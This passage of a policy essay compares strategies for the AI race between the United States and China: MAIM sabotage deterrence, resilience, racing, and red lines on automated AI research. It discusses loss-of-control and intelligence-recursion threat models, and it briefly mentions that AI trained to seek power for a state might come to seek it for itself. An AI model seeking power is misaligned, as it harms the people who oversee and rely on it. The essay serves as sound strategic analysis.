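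The strategy also calls for companies to guard model weights as closely as classified intelligence, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Yet Hendrycks told Frazier that protecting the companies against a superpower's spies would take many years, make them less competitive and probably make the standoff less stable. The two positions are compatible if companies can build security that stops a terrorist group but lets a superpower's intelligence service see enough to be reassured. No company would knowingly aim for that level of security, though, and AI that is good at finding software flaws may help defenders exceed it.

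Chip tracking is meant to limit the number of actors who have to be deterred. Threats work on governments that want to survive and can weigh risks, but they may not work on an extremist group or a reckless regime with a large stock of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments record who owns high-end chips, monitor shipments and stop smuggling. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate on this, because neither gains if terrorists acquire the means to make biological weapons. The draft treaty would also register chips, but to enforce a limit on everyone's computation, including that of the United States and China.

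Inspection is meant to reduce the risk that a state attacks the wrong building. From outside, a data centre that answers customers' questions can look much like one that trains a destabilizing model. A government that might lose a data centre to a rival's mistake has a reason to let inspectors in, so the threat of sabotage gives each side some leverage to demand openness. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory. It also suggests that AI systems could inspect the code and instructions at a site and report only whether the owner is keeping to the agreed limits, which would protect trade and military secrets. The paper calls this idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, which is itself a hard problem.

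A government can take some of these measures alone, such as announcing its red lines or moving its own data centres, but inspection and a ban on fortification need the rival's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a minimal version of MAIM could exist without new treaties, and that the more stable versions would include verification and enforcement. These versions begin to resemble the draft treaty, except that MAIM is meant to let ordinary AI development continue.

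### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan with three others. One is to leave AI developers alone, with no required safety tests, no export controls on chips and no limits on releasing model weights. Its supporters believe that restrictions would slow American companies and help China, and that AI will help defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that selling chips to anyone who can pay, and publishing the weights of dangerous models, would arm adversaries and terrorists. Their objection depends on how much harm future models could do in the wrong hands. They have a good case for caution on biological weapons, since a defender needs time to develop and distribute a vaccine after an attacker releases a pathogen.

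*Superintelligence Strategy* also considers a voluntary moratorium, starting either immediately or once tests show that a model has some hazardous ability such as expert hacking. It argues that militaries will want exactly the abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, and that even if governments signed a treaty, each would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would carry on itself. This is a strong objection to a pause that rests on goodwill, such as the six-month one in the 2023 open letter. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal or the MIRI draft, which include verification or force because Yudkowsky and MIRI also distrust unenforced promises.

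The authors spend more effort on the third plan, a single project that seeks a monopoly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Its appeal is that the United States would get there first and could then set terms for everyone else. Hendrycks gave Frazier several reasons to expect trouble:

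- The United States could not keep the project secret, because satellites would see the data centre and people would notice that several hundred leading researchers had vanished.
- Many of the best researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals, so a closed project would lose talent that it needed.
- The American lead had become too small by early 2025 to guarantee that the project would win.

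*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues from MAIM that China would not wait for the United States to achieve dominance or lose control of its AI, so a project intended to make America secure would provoke the attack its planners feared. A supporter of the monopoly plan could answer that China might be bluffing, or that a well-defended project could survive whatever China was willing to do. The paper's case against the plan is therefore only as strong as its case that sabotage would happen and would work.

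Hendrycks expects rivals to keep competing in robots, drones, chips and the use of AI in the economy, as the superpowers did during the Cold War after giving up hope of a nuclear monopoly. He worries particularly about Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips. He said many forecasters saw at least a 20% chance that China would invade the island during the decade.

### How the standoff is supposed to end

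MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably. In the meantime, AI below the dangerous level would make countries richer, giving them more to lose from conflict. In the paper's conclusion, they imagine that relations between the great powers then improve enough for those powers to begin a recursion together. It would be slow and supervised by several countries, and the participants would accept only a low risk of losing control and agree beforehand how to share the benefits.

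Hendrycks and colleagues differ from MIRI more sharply over this ending than over sabotage. Both would delay superintelligence but eventually allow someone to build it. Scher and colleagues would wait, perhaps for decades, for evidence that developers can align AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues expect to reach the supervised recursion through prosperity and diplomacy, and they say much less about the technical knowledge needed first. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would remove the fear of domination, but a joint project could still lose control of its AI.

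Hendrycks told Frazier that he put the chance of a catastrophe, or of things ending extremely badly, at about 50%, down from about 80% some years earlier. He said one reason for the change was that there was now more of a strategy. He rejects a moratorium despite this estimate, which shows how little he thinks voluntary restraint can achieve.

### A forecast or a proposal

Readers have disagreed about whether the paper makes a forecast or a proposal. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that it is unclear whether the paper means that the world will work this way or that it should. Delaney later treated it as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes it as proposing a deterrence regime.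 The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, urged policymakers to put the strategy into action, which suggests that it also saw the paper as a proposal.

The paper contains both, and it helps to set them side by side.

| Subject | What the authors predict | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| A bid for AI dominance | Rivals will threaten to sabotage it, and will do so if necessary | Make the escalation ladder and red lines clear beforehand |
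| Large data centres | They will be very hard to protect | Agree not to fortify them, and build them away from cities |
| Agreement between rivals | Deterrence can begin without a treaty | Add inspection and other verification |
| Superintelligence | The standoff may postpone it | Build it later, slowly and under joint supervision |

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line in much the same place. By default, they expect "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack one another's projects on poor information, and they recommend measures to turn this into stable deterrence. A commenter who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's post conceded that it could have been clearer, and gave its recommendation a different emphasis. In the commenter's reading, AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage today by good luck, and states should work to keep them vulnerable as the technology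 changes, for example if developers come to need fewer chips or can spread them over many sites.

In a question-and-answer appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. The denial is fair, but they do advocate making a threat credible, which includes building the means to carry it out. A government that followed their advice would have to be prepared to attack if deterrence failed.

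Hendrycks also said in the interview that his prediction was about where the world might be later, and that he did not think China was considering such a policy yet. This bears on an argument against him from the journalist Robert Wright, which a reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter passed on. Wright argued that a rational adversary of the United States should already have begun to sabotage American AI, and apparently none has. Governments may not have grasped the stakes yet, or an adversary may be sabotaging projects covertly. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the prediction difficult to test, and it would be hard to tell successful deterrence from indifference.

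If China would attack an American project on the verge of superintelligence, as MAIM predicts, the United States could slow down and negotiate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that it could also threaten massive retaliation, harden its data centres and conceal its progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines. It would also preserve the chance of an American victory, which MAIM gives up. The choice therefore depends partly on whether one wants any country to have that chance. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the attempt would be too dangerous for everyone, including the country that made it.

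### Qualified support from opponents of a race

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar view of the race by a different argument. They ask whether putting speed ahead of everything else to get AGI first is in a country's own interest. They start by granting most of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI could give its owner the power to dominate others. Then they adjust the payoffs step by step. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes, so 4 is better than 3 but not by any particular amount.

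The last column of this table is not theirs. It is an illustration of what effective sabotage would do to their game.

| What happens | Payoff to a country, as supporters of a race see it | After adding catastrophic risks | After doubting that the winner would dominate | If the other side can sabotage a racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
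| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), although both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff when both race, because haste raises the risk of misuse, nuclear war and losing control. They also lower the payoff of racing alone, because an advantage large enough for domination might require a very long lead, which rivals could shorten by sabotage or by stealing the model.

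They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true in the strict sense, since a country whose rival holds back now does equally well by racing or not. But racing still does better if the rival races, so a cautious government looking only at those payoffs might still race. It would hold back only if the payoffs or its expectations of the rival changed. They suggest two possible ways to bring about such a change, deterrence and cooperation.

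The illustrative column shows how deterrence could make holding back the better choice whether the rival holds back (3 beats 1) or races (2 beats 1). A country that races loses its project, and one that holds back is safe from domination because it can sabotage the racer. This assumes that sabotage works and does not start a war. If a failed attack led to nuclear war, the payoff of 2 would be far too high.

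Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give deterrence limited support. They agree that states in a race would consider both sabotage and physical attack, which supports the paper's prediction, but they use similar reasoning and add no new evidence about what governments would do. They also think deterrence could allow time for safety research and for political institutions to adapt, and that it deserves particular attention if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seems imminent. They don't expect it to last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually leave no large, obvious target.

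Their main warning is that the lower rungs of the ladder, covert sabotage and cyberattack, may stop working before then. Companies and governments will improve security as the stakes rise, advanced AI may find and repair flaws in their software, and better surveillance may make it harder to place or recruit insiders. If defenders can stop both kinds of attack, a rival can threaten only a missile strike. A state that wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence at some site would then have to choose between doing nothing and launching a strike that could lead to nuclear war.

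The possible loss of milder forms of sabotage is a serious problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, because those options make their plan less frightening than Yudkowsky's. It is also the best argument for their advice against hardening. But the security that would block those options is mostly what any company would want against thieves, so the options could disappear without any government setting out to defy the agreement.

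Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence requires everyone it targets to know about it, and in a crisis someone may not have been told. However, a race would also raise the danger of nuclear escalation, and they do not claim to know whether a race or a deterrence regime would be worse.

They also suggest that prolonged deterrence might produce more dangerous AI, a possibility the debate has mostly neglected. Rival governments would want systems that favour their own side, watch the enemy closely and push back hard without starting a war. Training systems to do this might encourage them to seek power, and a system that seeks power for a state is closer to one that seeks it for itself. They treat this risk as uncertain, since governments would want loyal and assertive systems even without deterrence, and deterrence might give researchers time to find better alignment methods. For these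 reasons they prefer cooperation through enforceable agreements with verification, and see deterrence as a fallback while governments try to negotiate them.

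## Alternatives that reject the threat

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would keep deterrence as a fallback. Other writers would not issue the threat at all, although they agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that a frightened government might attack a rival's data centres. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, want to make such attacks unlikely to succeed. Others want the United States to reach AGI first, a policy that could include a promise to retaliate against anyone who interferes. Such a promise is also a declaration, but it protects a country's own projects without forbidding a rival's.

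### Restraint and resilience

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, was an early critic of MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM could put the great powers on a hair trigger. Mazarr later proposed an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

He expects the danger to come as a long series of separate incidents. Someone might use AI to design a lethal pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and some AI systems might do serious damage that no one intended. He thinks few of the deliberate attacks would come from a great power, and none would give one country command over the rest. Threatening to bomb Chinese data centres would do nothing about most of these incidents.

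The first of the four elements in Mazarr's plan is a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, which Washington could write into its official doctrine. He doesn't expect much from promises alone, since the two governments trust each other too little, but he sees them as a base for further steps, such as joint work to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI-driven capabilities, so that other countries don't conclude that it means to subjugate them.

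Analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, are suspicious of proposals to slow AI. They argue that China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. That is a fair objection to a cap on training, but Mazarr's pledge not to sabotage rival projects slows nobody. It would help the leading country most, because it protects the lead. It is harder to explain why Beijing would sign. China would gain some safety for its own projects and some assurance about how Washington would use its AI, but it would give up a means of stopping the United States in an emergency.

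Mazarr also wants much better intelligence. American agencies would try to learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, detect misuse and loss of control early, and work out who was behind an attack. He thinks this will come to matter more than reports on foreign armies.

The third element is continued investment in AI, so that no rival gets decisively ahead. A government roughly level with its rival has less reason to do something desperate. If both governments follow this advice, however, the race continues, and nothing in the plan forbids an intelligence recursion.

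The plan centres on resilience. For the AI industry, this means hiding, dispersing and duplicating facilities and defending them against digital and physical attack. For everyone else, it means protecting critical infrastructure, making software far more secure, training the public, and preparing essential services to keep running when some of their systems fail.

Mazarr models his alternative on the secure second strike. In his view, nuclear peace held because neither superpower could attack first without facing retaliation, and MAIM reverses this by making a standing threat of attack the basis of stability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their scheme works by pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation.

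Mazarr asks for both transparency and concealment, which seem to conflict. If each country hides its own facilities while trying to learn everything about the other's, each will probably know less than it does now. He may mean openness about policy and secrecy about sites, which is how navies treat missile submarines. Their approximate number and purpose are widely known, but their locations are secret. But rivals already understand the weapons a submarine carries, whereas they would not know what was being built in a hidden data centre.

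Resilience also offers little protection against the outcome Yudkowsky fears, because a society can recover from a cyberattack or an epidemic but not from extinction. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, and if AI advances gradually, engineers may learn from failures that people survive. Scher and colleagues reject this hope because they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems too capable to allow a second attempt.

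### Riding out the transition

RAND has also published a strategy that requires no agreement with China. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of the danger of an all-out race, which they attribute to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In nuclear strategy, a force rides out an attack if enough of it survives to respond. They want the United States to be able to get through the arrival of AGI in a similar way, whatever course that arrival takes.

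Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. Their priority is to avoid disaster during the AI race and keep as many choices as possible open for later leaders. They don't present these measures as a way to win the race, and they don't want to slow it.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique posted on a blog, describes the measures in more detail. Its anonymity is a reason for caution, but its account fits the strategy's stated aims. The measures include hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure, building in redundancy, protecting key staff, and developing defensive systems that use AI. Two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, would work with the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office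 to spot dangerous military uses of AI abroad and develop countermeasures quickly.

In the critic's account, the RAND authors object that a sprint to AGI depends on five things going right:

- The United States gets to AGI first.
- The benefits arrive quickly.
- Rivals do nothing destabilising in the meantime.
- The advantage lasts.
- The disruption to society stays manageable.

Each of the five conditions might be reasonable alone, but a strategy that needs all five is fragile. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 33%. They are probably not independent, and some make others less likely. The faster and more lasting the advantage looks, the more reason a rival has to attack before the United States gets it.

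The critic also sees a contradiction between Frelinger and Mueller's doubt that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, which they count against MAIM, and their call for an intelligence centre that would detect dangerous AI capabilities early. The critic concedes that detecting a threshold and detecting an application might be different tasks. They probably are, because a laboratory can cross a threshold without any outward sign, but an army that wants a new kind of drone or submarine detector has to build the equipment, test it and train people to use it.

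Mistakes would also do less harm under Rideout. If American analysts wrongly concluded that China was close to a new weapon, the United States would waste money on a countermeasure, whereas under a policy of sabotage it might attack a harmless data centre. This is probably the best argument for Rideout, because it holds even if the analysts are often wrong.

The critic doubts that rideout would be relatively cheap, as the RAND researchers describe it. Spreading chips over many sites makes them less efficient, and securing data centres takes engineers away from improving models. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that defending AI projects against sabotage would put a country at a serious disadvantage in the competition. Private companies own most of the facilities, and their investors may see little reason to pay for protection against a war. Some RAND researchers answer that resilience could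 become a competitive advantage, because if damaging AI incidents become common, the firms and countries that cope best may overtake the others. That is plausible for protection against accidents and criminals, but less so for a spare data centre that a company keeps in case of a missile strike.

### Keeping the lead and protecting it

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose plan Hendrycks and colleagues rejected, wanted the sprint that Rideout is meant to avoid. The first of 32 recommendations to Congress in its November 2024 annual report was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain.

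Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the commissioners had in mind something looser than a secret government laboratory. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He also mentioned the Apollo programme, which is perhaps a closer model. Contracting weakens one of Hendrycks's objections, that rivals would notice hundreds of researchers vanishing, because the researchers could stay in their jobs. It also means that the project would rely on the companies' security, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider remarkably lax.

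According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the lead varying from one critical technology to another. If AGI brings a decisive advantage, a close race is a reason to spend heavily, because a small lead could decide the outcome. A close race is equally a reason to doubt that the United States would win.

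Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest claim about what winning the race would bring in a widely read essay. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises him and quotes his prediction of a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent for a lasting advantage. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and the United States never used its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. The case for a race therefore depends on an AI lead lasting longer or doing more than the nuclear one did. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) tries to model when it would. It distinguishes early gains that fade from gains that reinforce themselves, and treats either as possible.

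Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, makes a case for speed that doesn't depend on domination. She locates the main danger in the period before AGI arrives, when governments know little about one another's capabilities and may miscalculate, and argues that a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, replies that the danger comes from haste, because companies and governments in a race cut corners on safety and security. Brundage's argument seems stronger for a race like the one the Commission proposed. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, and a government racing for a military advantage has good reason to keep its progress secret.

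A country racing to build superintelligence might defend itself with an option that Wildeford and Delaney describe but do not recommend, which is to promise massive retaliation, harden its projects and reveal little about them. A threat of retaliation is fairly credible against a missile strike, which everyone can see and attribute, but much less so against malware that spoils a training run. Hardening helps protect against malware, and secrecy makes it hard for a rival to choose a target or know when to attack.

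The promise would extend existing policy. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a Chinese leader might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most governments also still see AI training as a normal activity and an attack on a data centre as an outrage, so the United States would have their sympathy if it retaliated.

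Some critics of MAIM think that accepting it would lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They also note that American voters might see a deal made under threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail. The Chinese government would not share the hope for a more liberal and democratic world, and it could use the same doctrine to protect its own project.

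The most serious objection to racing under this kind of protection is that it makes a project heading for loss of control harder to stop. Neither rivals nor the public would know enough to object, and the promise of retaliation would discourage anyone from intervening. A defender could reply that a country with a secure lead can use part of it to work on safety, whereas one that fears sabotage or defeat has to hurry. This works only if the lead is large and the leader is willing to use it up. Neither is likely if the race is as close as the Commission thought.

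### One leap or many steps

Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how superintelligence would arrive. He thinks it will emerge through many small advances, with no single threshold that a rival could recognise. Progress would be uneven. AI might far surpass humans in some fields but advance slowly in biology or strategic decisions, where outcomes depend on many interacting causes and on chance. Even a brilliant discovery has to be validated, and any product has to be manufactured. If he is right, no country will have a moment of absolute superiority, and a state can be slightly behind without coming under another's control.

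Hendrycks and Khoja expect a leap if developers hand AI research over to AI. Delaney thinks progress has been fairly steady so far, but humans led the research during that period. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the leap would be instantaneous, since they cite projections that a recursion would take months to years. The remaining dispute is whether a rival several months behind could still defend itself at the end of the recursion.

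The Commission and Aschenbrenner are closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than to Mazarr because they also expect the race to give its winner a decisive advantage, but they think the United States should try to win. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* contrasts this sprint to a finish line with a marathon, in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy.

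How people imagine the race affects what they are willing to do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on exercises in which participants considered how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. Their views on the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity were inclined to act against China's progress. A real crisis would differ from an exercise, but officials would face the same question with similarly little evidence. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI lead would last.

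Resilience would fail only if one country's leap in AI removed the other's ability to retaliate. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives several reasons to doubt that AGI could do this. No one could test a disarming strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a warhead. A country that kept its nuclear deterrent could therefore survive being second, which is most of what Mazarr's argument for resilience requires.

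An OpenAI paper on international security describes a hypothetical case that would test Fearon's confidence, in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines went on its first deployment, detection science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the class's service. Faster research would also help designers make submarines quieter, but a navy plans its fleet decades ahead and might not be able to react in time. The blog's critic similarly objects to Rideout that if AI improves itself at machine speed, riding out the transition may only postpone defeat.

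Mazarr would reply that strong intelligence gathering and a roughly equal AI industry would soften the effect of a sudden jump. A country with its own advanced AI could also speed up its defences. This is a good answer for the United States and China but not much help to Russia, which Hendrycks and Khoja give as an example of a nuclear power with a weak AI industry that might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

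### Whether hardening calms or provokes

Mazarr thinks hardening data centres promotes stability, because an attack that would fail is not worth launching. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that hardened its projects while refusing to be inspected or to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions, and that other states could then justifiably consider "sober next steps".

The two sides draw on different parts of the Cold War. The superpowers protected their missile silos and submarines so that they could retaliate after an attack, and this made everyone safer. But they were worried enough about missile shields to limit them by treaty. If AI develops in many steps, a data centre is more like a power station than a silo or a shield, and protecting it shouldn't worry anyone much. If a data centre could produce a leap to dominance, protecting it is closer to building a shield.

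A simple calculation shows what each side is counting on. Let $p$ be the chance, as a rival sees it, that a project will lead to domination if left alone. Let $s$ be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and $r$ the chance that the attack would start a ruinous war. Suppose the rival considers domination and ruinous war equally bad. It gains from attacking only if

$$p > \frac{r}{s}$$

The table shows how strongly the rival would have to fear domination before an attack made sense. The numbers are illustrative.

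| Chance that the attack works | If the risk of ruinous war is 10% | If the risk of ruinous war is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 33% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | Never worth attacking |

Hardening moves the rival down the table, and a credible promise of retaliation moves it to the right. Both make an attack less attractive, as Mazarr supposes and as Wildeford and Delaney do too. But neither side of the dispute can treat $p$, the rival's estimate of the chance of domination, as fixed. A rival that puts $p$ at 10%, and believes an attack would have an 80% chance of success and a 10% risk of ruinous war, holds back. If the other country then buries its largest data centre, the chance of a successful attack might fall to 30%. The rival still holds back if the bunker raises $p$ to 25%, but if it raises $p$ to 50%, the rival attacks because of a measure meant to deter it.

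Hardening a site would be most dangerous during construction, when the rival is already alarmed and the site is still easy to hit. The case for hardening is therefore stronger while rivals are relaxed about AI than when one of them thinks a recursion is near. But companies are most likely to want serious protection once their systems have become valuable enough to attack.

The measures a government combines with hardening also affect $p$. Mazarr would add pledges and public reassurance, and Frelinger and Mueller say openly that they are not trying to win. Wildeford and Delaney's option adds secrecy and a possible bid for victory. That combination would frighten a rival most, so the option relies heavily on the threat of retaliation. Even the RAND strategies might not reassure Beijing because, as the blog's critic points out, Chinese leaders could see the hardening and protection of infrastructure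 as preparation for a breakout.

Hendrycks and Khoja object to hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, which leaves room for much ordinary protection. Backup power, better defences against hackers, and several known sites instead of one would make an AI industry more resilient without hiding what it was doing. The two sides disagree mainly about deep bunkers and secret clusters for the largest training runs. Mazarr's list includes concealment, which should do little harm if progress is gradual, as he believes, but a rival that expects a leap would see it as a reason to act early.

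## Whether a threat could stop a determined rival

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to attack one another's data centres only rarely, because the owner of a dangerous project would foresee the attack and give the project up. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, tested that expectation in April 2025 against a checklist that draws on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence.

### Seven conditions

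In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis lists seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the threatening state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival stands to gain.
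7. The rival weighs costs and benefits when it decides.

His example is the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. The first three conditions are largely met there, because China cannot seize the island by force without launching an attack, an invasion fleet is hard to hide, and everyone knows what an invasion is. People who doubt American deterrence over Taiwan mostly doubt the fifth and sixth conditions, which concern whether the United States would really fight and whether China would mind the consequences.

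Abecassis thinks that with AI, the problems begin with the first condition on the list. Under MAIM, the United States and China would also each threaten the other, so the conditions have to hold in both directions.

### Thousands of AIs doing research

Hendrycks has proposed a fairly specific red line, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He considers this the most credible path to superintelligence, and says that the process would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. He and his colleagues give the example of 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher producing a tenfold speed-up overall. The red line would not cover most uses of AI, including AI that helps human researchers.

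Abecassis's main objection is that the line comes very late. Once AI systems able to run a recursion are at work, a rival has almost no margin for error. He compares the problem to nuclear "breakout", the time a state needs to turn a permitted activity into a weapon. Writing software with AI would be permitted, and the same systems might soon afterwards produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. If a recursion made progress ten times faster, and a government took one month to notice it and two more to agree on a response, its rival would by then have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

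Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion lasting months to years would leave time to disrupt it. A three-month delay would be tolerable if the recursion lasted two years but disastrous if it lasted four months, so their reply is reassuring only towards the longer end of their range. They add that if the line turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states enforce an earlier one.

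A country could also approach the line by small steps, each too minor to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney raise it against MAIM as well. Suppose AIs did nine-tenths of a laboratory's research at 100 times human speed while people did the rest at the old pace. The work would go about nine times as fast as before, close to the tenfold speed-up in the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and the laboratory could truthfully say that its research was not fully automated. The actual speed-up would be smaller, because this estimate leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

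METR (2026), a Berkeley research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a similar point in May when it criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

One remedy is to move the line back to when a developer has a model capable of running a recursion, even if nobody has used it to do so. Abecassis sees three problems with that. A model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a line based on research ability would cover a lot of ordinary commercial development. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding flaws in software. And a model can become much more capable after its main training, when engineers refine it or connect it to new tools, so a test it passed early on may soon be out of date. Developers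 themselves struggle with these problems, and a foreign government would have to deal with them from a distance.

### How near the line AI research already is

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on how the line would work in practice. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI either led or collaborated closely with people in over 90% of the work, and none of the work had reached AL5.

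About 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform, three times the number of copies in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration. The agents of 2026 are much less capable than the tireless world-class researchers in that illustration. But "thousands of AIs" no longer distinguishes a dangerous project from a normal one, so the line now depends entirely on the words "fully automated".

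People are still heavily involved. Agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to a company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* That share will presumably shrink as people learn to trust the agents with more. A supervisor who checks every step may later check every tenth step, and then only read a weekly summary, so it would be hard to name the day when full automation arrived.

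The pace has also changed quickly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In September it still reported no sustained doubling. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI.

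Five days later Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The day before, Anthropic had said that it did not think its newest released model met the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain.

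These figures point to gradual progress so far. A doubling is far short of the tenfold speed-up in the recursion scenario. A country six months behind a developer moving at twice the old rate is behind by about a year of progress at the old rate, which is uncomfortable but probably not enough for the developer to dominate it. Anthropic's staff guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but overall progress had only about doubled. Some of the gap is probably exaggeration, since METR had warned in May that such surveys are hard to calibrate. Some of it may be due to a bottleneck that OpenAI describes in its own laboratory, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Computing power may become another bottleneck.

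The same evidence gives little assurance that progress will stay gradual. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast by the standards of diplomacy, and METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration, although Anthropic did not let it publish that part of the analysis. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had expected AI to be able to build itself by the end of 2028 but has since moved his estimate to 2027, according to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026). *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

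If progress stays gradual, rivals will have more time to react, but there may never be a clear moment when they can agree that someone has crossed the line. Abecassis predicted in 2025 that the help AI gives to researchers would increase smoothly.

### Watching from abroad

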